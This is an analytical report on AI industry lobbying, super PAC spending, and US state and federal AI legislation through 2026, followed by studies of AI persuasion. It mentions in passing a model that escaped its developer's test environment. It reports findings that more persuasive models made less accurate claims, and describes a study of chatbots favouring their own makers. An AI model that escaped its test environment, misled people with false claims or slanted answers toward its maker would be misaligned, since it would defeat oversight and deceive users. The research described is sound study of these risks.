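In November, Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins and flipped more than 40 House seats. Before the vote, Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

Leading the Future spent more on the South Carolina Senate race than on any other competitive race, backing the Republican Darline Graham. Stan puts this spending at $4.8 million, although Gage says federal records show $3.2 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future also backed Republicans who lost close House races in Montana and North Carolina. A month before the election, Sam Altman had said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, and Brockman had cancelled a planned second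 donation of $25 million, partly because of a revolt inside OpenAI.

Critics' groups did better and also spent more. As of 6 November, Gage counts $27.9 million in spending by pro-industry super PACs and $44.4 million by those that favour safety rules. Stan cites another tracker that puts all AI super PACs' spending at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The totals probably differ because the trackers count different groups as AI groups.

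Guardrails Alliance opposed five candidates in the general election and Tomorrow Together opposed six, and all of them lost. Gage scores this as 11 out of 11, but Senator Jon Husted of Ohio was on both lists, so there were only ten candidates. Nine were Republicans in a very bad year for Republicans. The defeat of the one Democrat, Jimmy Gomez of California, is more informative because a national swing to the Democrats can't explain it, but it is only one race. Some Democrats had warned that opposing members of their own party could help elect Republicans who are less inclined to regulate AI.

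Public First's results show the effect of party more clearly, because it backed candidates on both sides. Gage lists nine of them.

| Public First's candidates | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 4 | 0 |
| Republicans | 1 | 4 |

In one Florida district, the industry group Leading the Future backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and the safety group Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won, and the simplest explanation is that he was a Democrat. His win counts against the claim that safety money beat industry money in the midterms.

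People also disagree about how much voters cared about AI. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI didn't decide most people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to their success in capitalising on anxiety about AI and technology. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is compatible with Hashim's claim, because a lifelong Democrat can call AI a major factor and still vote as she would have without it.

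Voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on local data centres across ten states. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. The measures had no party labels, so they are better evidence of what people thought about AI companies than the candidate races are. But places with strong opposition to data centres are more likely to hold a vote on them, and a voter who dislikes a noisy building and a higher electricity bill may have no opinion on whether the government should test AI models.

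### What a win rate measures

Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, was the model for Leading the Future. After the midterms, a spokesman told a newsletter that Fairshake had backed winners in 86 of its 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, counted wins in all 74 races where Fairshake's candidate was a clear or likely favourite and in 10 of the 18 competitive races. Fairshake had raised its win rate by giving relatively small amounts to candidates who were going to win anyway.

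A gift to a member who was always going to win could still be useful to the donor, because the member may be grateful and will usually take the donor's calls. The win rate doesn't measure either effect.

Even with the safe seats removed, win rates are a weak measure of a network's influence, because close races are noisy. Suppose a network's ads add one percentage point to its candidate's margin in toss-up races, and other factors vary that margin with a standard deviation of about 5 points. The ads then raise the chance of winning from 50% to 58%. A network with no effect would lose three such races in a row 12.5% of the time, and one with this effect would do so 7.5% of the time. Leading the Future's three losses are therefore only 1.7 times as likely if its ads had no effect as if they had this one, even before allowing for the national swing. Detecting an effect of this size reliably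 would take about 300 toss-up races.

Larger sums don't necessarily have larger effects either. Donors often spend most where they expect a close race or their candidate is in trouble, so a network can lose its most expensive races even if its money helped in every one. Crypto groups spent $64 million trying to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate in Ohio, and he won. Neither White nor anyone else claims to know how large Brown's margin would have been without that spending.

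Super PACs' effect on candidates they never attacked may matter more than the races in these tallies. If a member drops an AI bill because she has seen what happened to Bores, the industry gains without spending anything on her race. Eliosoff said he stepped in because he feared politicians would feel they "can't say anything". This deterrence depends on fear, so it should weaken when the industry publicly loses races. White thinks crypto's hold over Congress has diminished for this reason, and Hashim expects members to be less afraid of AI industry money than they were.

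Leading the Future still has more than $20 million and says it's committed for several election cycles. A legislator who expects it to spend that money well in 2028 might keep quiet whatever happened in 2026. But she would also have to consider the other side's money, which didn't exist on this scale two years ago and now gives members who oppose AI safety rules some reason to be afraid as well.

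## Whether unequal persuasion has changed AI policy

Developers could sound more confident than their critics, meet more senators and hire more lobbyists without changing any law. To show that these advantages have changed AI policy, researchers would have to establish that a policy would have been different if both sides had had the same access, staff and skill, with each keeping its own evidence.

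Nobody can rerun a real bill with the two sides' advantages swapped, as was possible in the arithmetic for the invented hearing. The best substitute is to ask whether lawmakers were undecided beforehand, whether the bill's text changed after one side got involved, and whether something else explains the change equally well.

### When the industry gets what it asked for

The easiest evidence to collect is a match between what companies asked for and what the government did. Carpenter warned that such a match doesn't prove capture, because officials may have chosen the same rule for good reasons or under someone else's pressure. In a 2013 essay on detecting capture, he argued that an investigator should first say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. The investigator should then show that policy moved away from it and toward the industry's interest, and that the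 industry's efforts plausibly caused much of the move.

Outcomes that match the industry's wishes are the weakest evidence of its influence when it wants a bill to fail, because most bills fail anyway. If 97% of AI bills would fail without company influence, and all of them would fail if companies controlled Congress, a failed bill is only 1.03 times as likely under company control. A governor's veto is better evidence, since California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed only about one in six of the bills that reached him in 2024. If the industry could guarantee a veto, one would be about six times as likely as without its influence. The true ratio is lower, because governors veto contested bills more often whoever is lobbying.

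Capture and persuasion asymmetry also overlap only partly. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) counts an outcome as capture only if it results from industry influence, but a company could exert that influence by hiding test results, without any advantage in style or status. An executive who speaks well could also talk a committee out of a bad bill, which would involve a persuasion asymmetry but not capture.

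### What policy experts think is happening

Much lobbying happens in private, so Wei and colleagues interviewed people who see it. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024 with congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, mostly in the United States. The table shows the number of interviews in which people named each of the six most common channels of influence.

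| Channel | Interviews | What companies do |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steer which problems and solutions officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobby through meetings, dinners and briefings |
| Academic capture | 10 | Shape research through funding and computing power |
| Information management | 9 | Withhold information or release it selectively |
| Status | 7 | Benefit from officials' deference to technical prestige and fame |
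| Media capture | 7 | Influence what the press reports |

Of status, information management and agenda-setting, only status is clearly a persuasion asymmetry. One interviewee said that executives who oppose regulation dismiss outside experts as old and out of date, and present "the builders" as the people who understand AI. Another said that some officials like being close to "the cool tech CEO". Information management changes the evidence itself. Agenda-setting may or may not be a persuasion asymmetry, depending on whether a company changes the subject with good arguments or by being present when others are not.

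A former congressional staffer described a subtler kind of agenda-setting, in which companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they know more. The staffer compared this to debating the military on its own statistics. A legislator who loses such an argument may still be right about the policy.

These are perceptions, and the method probably raised the counts. The interviewer showed people a table of possible channels before asking which mattered most, and people can easily agree that companies set agendas. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose models. Interviewees could also name a channel without naming a law it had changed. Most did not think the industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many worried about how much influence it had.

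Most of them feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to hurt their competitors, and one of those three, an economist, thought that worry didn't apply to a market where a single training run costs billions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, does fear that rules will hurt large companies' competitors. He argues that large technology firms know more than regulators and care more about the details than any voter does, so new laws tend to copy the firms' internal practices, which smaller rivals struggle to match.

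The two fears are compatible, because a company that wants no law at all will still, if a law is coming, want one that requires what it already does. The former staffer told Wei and colleagues much the same thing.

### Comments on federal rules

Written comments are the one channel where outsiders can read everything each side submitted. Tran and colleagues found that universities and civil society groups cite more than twice as many sources as businesses do in comments of equal length. In a comment of average length, they cite between nine and ten sources, while businesses cite about four.

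Commenters also cite different kinds of sources. Businesses cited about 17 research articles and six legal sources for every 100 websites. Universities cited research at roughly eight times the business rate, and trade associations cited legal sources at about three times the business rate. Tran and colleagues suggest that some commenters rely on assertion or their own authority where others cite evidence.

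Tran and colleagues expected businesses to cite their own work more than other organisations do, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations accounted for 55% of all self-citations, including 13 civil society groups and ten businesses. When businesses did cite their own research, however, 64% of it was preprints, which had not been peer reviewed, compared with 38% for universities.

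These findings count against the theory of information capture, in which companies influence an agency by overwhelming it with more technical material than it can check. Only one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned this tactic. But the comparison between companies and universities holds comment length constant. In the model, doubling a comment's length multiplies its citations by about 2.4, so a company could match a university by writing twice as much.

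Withholding came up in nine interviews, but the counts don't measure it because a test result that a company leaves out of its comment can't be counted. Many of the 40 requests for comment also never led to a regulation, so in those cases Tran and colleagues had no outcome to compare the comments with. A company that can phone the agency may also put less effort into its written comment.

Research on subjects other than AI has measured policy outcomes, with conflicting results. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee, in *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), compared almost 1,700 comments with more than 30 federal rules from 1994 to 2001. Agencies appeared to change rules as businesses wanted, but not as other groups wanted. Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias.

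Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of 854 rules from 2017 to 2023, suggests caution in treating citations as evidence of influence. Agencies often cite comments they go on to reject, particularly comments from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to protect a rule in court while keeping control of its content. A final rule can therefore cite a company throughout without adopting what the company asked for.

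The type of request also matters. *When Will They Listen?*, an older study of economically important rules, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording led to changes more than half the time, and substantive requests significantly less often. Small wording changes favour commenters who have lawyers to look for them, and a clarification can be worth a lot to a company that has to comply with the rule.

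Some groups on the critics' side have little success in changing rules. In a random sample of 182 rulemakings, *The Environmental Justice Movement and Bureaucratic Policymaking* found that community groups and tribal governments were among the organisations least likely to get the changes they wanted. Change was more likely when public interest law firms raised the same concerns. The difference seems to come from the firms' skill and resources, though they may also have picked stronger cases.

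Studies of public comments may miss the most important stage of rulemaking. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, cite research that documents extensive influence by organised interests before an agency publishes a proposal. They also describe huge submissions that seem designed for a later lawsuit. A company preparing for a lawsuit may not care whether its submission persuades the agency.

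The largest set of AI comments shows why a match between comments and policy proves little. In early 2025 the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan and received 10,068 responses. Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, sorted them with a language model after discarding 485 as unserious, off-topic or vague. Of the remaining 9,583, only 16 came from large technology companies and 249 from smaller technology firms and investors. The rest went into a "civil society" group that included private individuals, trade associations and companies such as PepsiCo.

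The clearest division was over preemption. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several investors wanted federal rules to override state ones, while civil society groups tended to welcome state experiments. The companies disagreed on much else, with Microsoft and IBM stressing trust and voluntary standards and Anthropic wanting mandatory tests for national security risks.

America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding federal money. This pleased the 16 companies that had commented on the plan and went against the wishes of thousands of individual commenters. But the January order that commissioned the plan had already called for removing barriers to American leadership in AI. The administration held this view before it read any comments, so the companies' letters explain little of the outcome.

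### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Unequal persuasion is more likely to have led to the veto of California's SB 1047, because the governor seemed undecided. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

OpenAI, Google, Meta, prominent investors and Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, opposed California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union and more than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies supported it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got many of them, and then told Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The industry's lobbying failed to stop the bill in the legislature, where both houses passed it in August 2024 by about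 three to one.

The bill then depended on Governor Newsom. Twelve days before his veto, he said publicly that he worried about a "chilling effect", especially on open-source AI. In his veto message, he objected that the bill regulated models by their size instead of by how people used them, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

Opponents of California's SB 1047 had been making the arguments in Governor Newsom's veto message for months, as one would expect if they had persuaded him. But he would probably have considered the AI companies' presence in his state anyway. He had signed 17 other bills on generative AI in the previous 30 days, so he wasn't doing whatever the industry wanted. The bill's supporters included famous scientists and a billionaire, so it isn't clear that better advocacy would have saved it.

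Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill, trade groups opposed it, and OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following federal or European arrangements instead.

The table compares the California bills with New York's RAISE Act before and after Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes to it.

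| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act after changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 10%, then 30% of the cost of training compute | $1 million each | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

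Both states ended up with laws that require companies to disclose what they do but don't limit what they may release. Dickinson's theory predicts this outcome, because the leading developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily. Disclosure is also the kind of first step that Casper and colleagues and Newsom's expert group had recommended. SB 53's main provisions therefore don't show whether the companies' influence or the critics' arguments shaped the law.

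Audit requirements are a better test of industry influence, because audits produce evidence but cost companies more than publishing a plan. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have required outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. This is modest evidence that the industry's preferences mattered, though legislators may also have dropped the audits to make sure the governor, who had vetoed an earlier bill, would sign this one.

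### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act by large margins in June 2025. Governor Hochul had until the end of the year to act on it. New York governors often agree to sign a bill if legislative leaders promise to amend it afterwards. Trade groups and investors pressed her to weaken or veto the bill, while parents' groups and AI safety advocates pressed her to sign it. In November, Leading the Future named the bill's co-author, Alex Bores, as its first target. In December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but Hochul signed the bill the following week.

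New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition of changes that brought it close to California's SB 53. The changes removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum fines by 90%. They were negotiated privately, after a large majority of the legislature had publicly voted for the stronger text.

New York's bill is probably the best single example of what the bias argument predicts, since its text moved toward the industry's position at the stage when access mattered most. Hochul also had a respectable reason for the changes, because companies would find it easier to follow similar rules in New York and California. That can't be the whole explanation, because she kept the 72-hour deadline where California allows 15 days, and she added a new state office to oversee developers. She seems to have made her own judgement about each clause.

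It's hard to say what equal advocacy would have changed. If the critics had gotten as many meetings as the companies, Hochul might have kept larger fines, or she might have worried just as much about driving AI firms out of New York.

### The attempt to override state laws

Federal preemption is the companies' most widely shared demand, and Congress has so far refused it. The table shows the main attempts and their status in late November 2026.

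| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | Ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, in a budget bill | Senate removed it, 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | A second try, through the annual defence bill | Left out of the bill |
| December 2025 | Executive order creating a task force to sue states | In force |
| March 2026 | White House recommendations for a national standard | No law |
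| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year override | Became the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that federal law can displace state AI laws | Still a proposal |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Not passed, and undergoing a rewrite |

Republicans controlled both houses and the White House during the first two attempts to preempt state AI laws, and the industry's lobbying was growing fast. Quinlan (2025), in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, described the second attempt as Republicans "again shopping" the same language. The Senate's 99–1 vote against the ten-year ban suggests that the industry cannot always persuade Congress. State officials of both parties, children's advocates and musicians had lobbied against the ban.

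The industry has done better with the executive branch, which can act without a vote. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes how the December order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has consistently argued that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel state laws. But six months after the order, ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI.

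Colorado, however, did retreat from its 2024 law, which required developers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The change may reflect legal pressure rather than persuasion. Polis had also expressed reservations when he signed the original law, so he may have welcomed a reason to replace it.

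In May 2025 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, attacked the ten-year ban as "inviting the fox into the hen house". She also alleged that Republican leaders had killed a bipartisan privacy bill "the moment that Big Tech started lobbying against it" (Trahan, 2025). Her evidence is the timing, which would look the same if the leaders had disliked the bill all along and the lobbyists had merely agreed with them.

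A year later Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft that would override some state laws for three years, as reported in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, it offered critics several concessions. According to a document from Trahan's office (2026), it would "federalize" SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois law. LawAI, a legal research group, also found the draft's transparency duties similar to those of the California and New York laws. The draft added audits by independent organisations, which SB 53 lacks, and would authorise $100 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI models, up from $15 million.

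By 2026 the leading bipartisan proposal would have given critics stronger federal rules than any state had, and given companies a limit on what states could add. A safety group still told Roll Call that the plan did too little about advanced AI. When Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in July, it barred new state obligations on developers only in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI, which campaigns for AI safeguards, welcomed some of the revisions but objected to the remaining override of state rules and to the lack of any way for whistleblowers to report violations.

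On 19 November, two weeks after Democrats won the House, Trahan published a version with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law and override weaker ones. That is close to the opposite of the single national standard Google and OpenAI had asked for.

### Party, China and economic stakes

Party control explains much of federal AI policy. Trahan's position on state laws changed between July and November, and the most obvious event in between was the election. Opposition to the June draft also followed party lines. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, even though a Democrat had co-written it and two others had joined her. Few people can have been persuaded in that time. On the other side, Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill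 to regulate AI* (2026) described the White House as sceptical of any strict requirements on companies.

Party affiliation explains AI policy decisions in the states less well than in Congress. Democrats wrote California's SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, and Democratic legislatures passed them, but one Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 and another weakened the RAISE Act. If developers' advantages changed policy anywhere, they more likely did so in those states than in Congress, where the parties' positions were easier to predict.

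Fear of China gives legislators a reason to go easy on AI companies, and the companies encourage that fear. In their comments on the Action Plan, they often combined accelerating AI development and beating foreign rivals into a single argument. But the fear is older than the lobbying, and it doesn't always lead to less regulation. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, supported the FRONTIER Act's audits and disclosure rules because she thought that both innovation and guardrails were necessary "to stay ahead of our adversaries". *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, quotes her making this case days after a model had escaped its developer's test environment. A legislator who changes her mind because of an incident like that is responding to evidence, not to skilled persuasion.

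Economic stakes can also produce policies that favour developers without any persuasion. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that officials look after business because their own survival depends on investment and jobs. Newsom knew without being lobbied that AI companies were based in California. But the stakes were at least as high in 2025, when he signed SB 53, so they can't explain why he signed it after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. He probably signed SB 53 because it was weaker, though economic stakes may also explain why the bill that reached him was weaker.

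The industry's clearest defeats came in recorded votes on widely followed subjects, in the California legislature on SB 1047, in New York's on the RAISE Act and in the Senate on the ten-year ban. Its gains came from governors, agencies and lawsuits, often in the details of a text. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper predicted this pattern in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), arguing that business does best on issues that voters ignore. Four cases are too few to establish the pattern, and the SB 1047 veto fits poorly because newspapers around the world covered the veto.

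Trahan's floor would require someone to decide whether a state law is "more protective" than the federal one. That could be hard to judge if, for example, a state demanded faster incident reports but allowed smaller fines. Few voters will follow how Congress drafts the test for comparing state and federal laws, but the companies' lawyers will read every version.

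## AI systems as persuaders

A small advocacy group that can't pay lawyers to read every version of a bill can now ask a chatbot to read them and draft a letter to a senator. A developer can do the same, and may also have built the chatbot. AI could change the balance between developers and their critics both because each side can use it for advocacy and because the public can ask chatbots about the companies that made them.

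### AI against skilled human persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paid skilled people to compete with AI models at changing strangers' minds. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, before and after a text chat with a human or an AI that was trying to raise the rating. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. Other participants chatted with an AI about something non-political, which gave the researchers a baseline to subtract.

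The AI models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and were instructed to persuade by supplying information. The strongest human opponents were 56 competitive debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Points they moved people | AI's lead in points |
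|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The AI was also better at converting opponents. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human.

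Coaching didn't close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back for eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Their persuasiveness rose by one point, which could be chance. When the researchers compared each group with the AI conversations from its own study, the AI's lead had shrunk from 6.0 points to 4.1. (The 4.6 in the table comes from pooling the studies.)

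The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. Without those limits, the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about a minute and a half over each.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Canvassers from a British firm that had spent seven years raising money for Save the Children competed with an AI to persuade participants to donate from a £1 bonus. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

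Most of the persuasive effect faded within months. When the researchers surveyed participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they couldn't distinguish from zero. When participants had a second chance to donate, about four and a half months after the first, the researchers found no remaining effect from either.

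### Why the AI was ahead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because it supplied more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive they were. Sounding confident helps human speakers in some settings, but it doesn't seem to explain the AI's lead. The AI hedged less than the humans but also used fewer intensifying words, and adjusting for both made no difference.

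The slowdown is good evidence that volume matters, because the researchers assigned it at random. It's weaker evidence that the number of claims matters, because shorter messages also made participants enjoy the conversation less and feel less understood, though these ratings fell only about half as much as their ratings of the arguments. It's also unclear why more claims would help. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument a particular listener cares about, or listeners might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

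In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 people on the minimum wage and on college tuition for illegal immigrants. In the first, chatbots raised support for the tuition policy by 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. On the minimum wage, the chatbots moved opinion by almost 14 points, compared with an estimated shift of about 6 for an advertisement from an earlier study, after adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. In both experiments, Anthropic's Claude models tended to be the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least, with models from OpenAI and Google usually in between.

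Some chatbots were told to persuade with information, and others were told only to persuade. The information instruction made no difference overall. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive but cut the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5 from 20 points to 11. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Conversations in which the chatbot suggested a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, were the most persuasive, though it may have suggested action mostly to people who were already changing their minds.

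These results may be compatible. A chatbot that writes 600 words or more per conversation probably supplies plenty of information without being told to, and Chen and colleagues rated how prominent the evidence was instead of counting claims. Their comparison with advertisements sets a chat of several exchanges against a video of a minute or less, so the two differ in length. It shows what a campaign could achieve with each, assuming it could get people to sit through the chat.

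### Persuasive and inaccurate

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and larger study, suggests that making an AI more persuasive tends to make it less accurate. In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and the researchers checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Instructions to supply information made models 27% more persuasive than a plain instruction to persuade, and extra training made some of them up to 51% more persuasive, but these methods also made the models' claims less accurate.

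Participants in the 2026 experiments were poor at noticing inaccuracy. Their sense that a persuader had made things up barely correlated with the share of that persuader's claims that were false (0.05). False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with participants feeling they had learned a lot, and were about as persuasive. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

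Whether an AI advocate creates a persuasion asymmetry therefore depends on what it tells people. If a critic's chatbot changes a voter's mind with 30 true facts that the voter hadn't known, its advantage comes mostly from evidence. If a developer's chatbot does the same with 30 claims, ten of them false, much of its advantage is unrelated to the strength of its case. The voter usually will not know which happened. Correcting the false claims afterwards would also be slow. In the invented hearing, the professor needed a minute to answer each of the executive's claims, so answering 37 would have taken her more than half an hour.

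### Who gains from cheap advocacy

The strongest argument that AI will help critics is that it helps weak persuaders most. In the 2026 experiments, an elite debater moved people 3.6 points further than a random online worker did. If both had the same AI do the persuading instead, each would move people by about 12.9 points. The developers' supposed advantages include fame and rehearsal, neither of which matters in an anonymous chat.

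Critics may not need a developer's permission to build a persuasive AI system. In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that anyone can download, generate at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o.

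But the second model had learned what persuades people from 56,283 earlier conversations in which the researchers had measured changes of opinion. A local tenants' group or a small civil rights organisation can't easily collect data like that. Companies with hundreds of millions of users can collect it more easily, although they have no measure of opinion change for most of their users' conversations. The researchers have withheld most of the transcripts from their 2026 experiments, partly because others could use them to train persuasive models.

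Reach can matter more than skill. Suppose a critics' group uses the best AI available, which shifts opinion by 12.9 points per person, and can afford conversations with 10,000 voters. A trade group's tool is only as persuasive as an elite debater, at 8.3 points, but the group can afford to reach 50,000. The critics produce 129,000 points of opinion change and the trade group produces 415,000, more than three times as much. Most of the effect fades within months, so the side that can afford to contact voters again before the vote has a further advantage. A group that can't afford to reach many voters will gain more from using AI to write briefs and prepare arguments than from using it to talk to voters.

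Model size seems to matter less than later training. The 2025 study predicts that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would shift people's views only about 1.6 points further, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Knowing personal details about the listener added less than half a point on average. A company's advantage therefore lies mostly in how it trains its models, and it sells access to those models to anyone, including its critics.

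Even if everyone had equal access to the best AI, its suppliers could tilt a contest by deciding which positions their models will and won't defend, as Hackenburg and colleagues point out. There is little sign of this on the minimum wage and immigration. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, the models argued for their assigned side in every conversation except one, in which Claude discussed both sides. Critics might have more reason to worry when they ask a model to argue for strict limits on the company that built it, but none of these experiments compared how well models argue for and against rules on their own makers.

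### Letters and comments to officials

Campaigns that may have used AI to write to officials have more often been about gas and air pollution than AI policy, and AI's role in them is often unclear. In June 2025, Southern California's air quality regulator voted 7–5 against rules that would have gradually shifted sales from gas heaters to electric heat pumps. It had received more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules. A Los Angeles Times investigation traced the comments to CiviClick, a firm that advertises an AI-powered advocacy platform.

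Takemura reports in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* that CiviClick's chief executive denied using AI in this campaign, though the firm offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. The regulator's staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders. Only five replied, and three of those knew nothing about the letters. That is worrying, but five replies are too few to show how many of the 20,000 letters were fake. In March 2026 state lawmakers asked California's attorney general to investigate, according to CleanTechnica's *California lawmakers urge attorney general to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026).

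The consultant who hired CiviClick said that the platform "made the ultimate difference", but he was writing in a sponsored article in a trade magazine and had reason to exaggerate. Mass comments generally carry little weight in federal rulemaking, and *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) points out that the law doesn't require agencies to consider how many they receive. Members of a local board that rarely gets more than a few comments on anything may be easier to impress. The heater rules would have passed if two members had voted differently, so the comments could have decided the outcome by swaying only those two.

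Takemura describes similar complaints elsewhere. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to emails supporting a gas pipeline and learned that the constituents named as senders hadn't sent them. CiviClick was involved in that campaign too. In the San Francisco Bay Area, ten people said they had never sent the comments submitted in their names against air quality rules.

Ordinary people also use chatbots to write to officials on their own, outside any campaign. A Ukrainian-language article about British public bodies, *Державні органи Великої Британії борються з шквалом скарг, згенерованих чат-ботами* (Сизов, 2026), quotes a caseworker in a Labour MP's office who says that half the emails the office receives are some form of AI, and that they are longer and more tiring to deal with. This is one person's estimate, and some senders probably had real grievances that they couldn't have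 put into a formal letter before. Narayanan's *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on* lists 50 activities that AI has made easier, including letters to elected officials, comments on proposed regulations and testimony at public hearings.

When chatbots make it easier to write to a senator, each letter becomes weaker evidence that its sender cares about the issue. Suppose that 30% of constituents who cared deeply about a bill used to write, compared with 1% of those who barely cared. Those who cared deeply were then 30 times as likely to write. If chatbots raise these shares to 40% and 10%, they are only four times as likely, and a sensible senator will give each letter less weight. This would hurt whichever side depends on showing public support. In AI policy that is usually the critics, while a company's policy team that meets the senator's staff in person would be unaffected.

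### What models say about their makers

People also learn about AI companies by asking those companies' chatbots. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested whether the answers favour the company that built the model. Finke and Casper collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss them. Their 25 prompts included questions about whether a story was accurate, whether the user should cancel a subscription, and whether the company needed more regulation. Other AI models scored each answer from 1 to 5 on how favourable its tone and content were to the company and on how much damaging information it left out.

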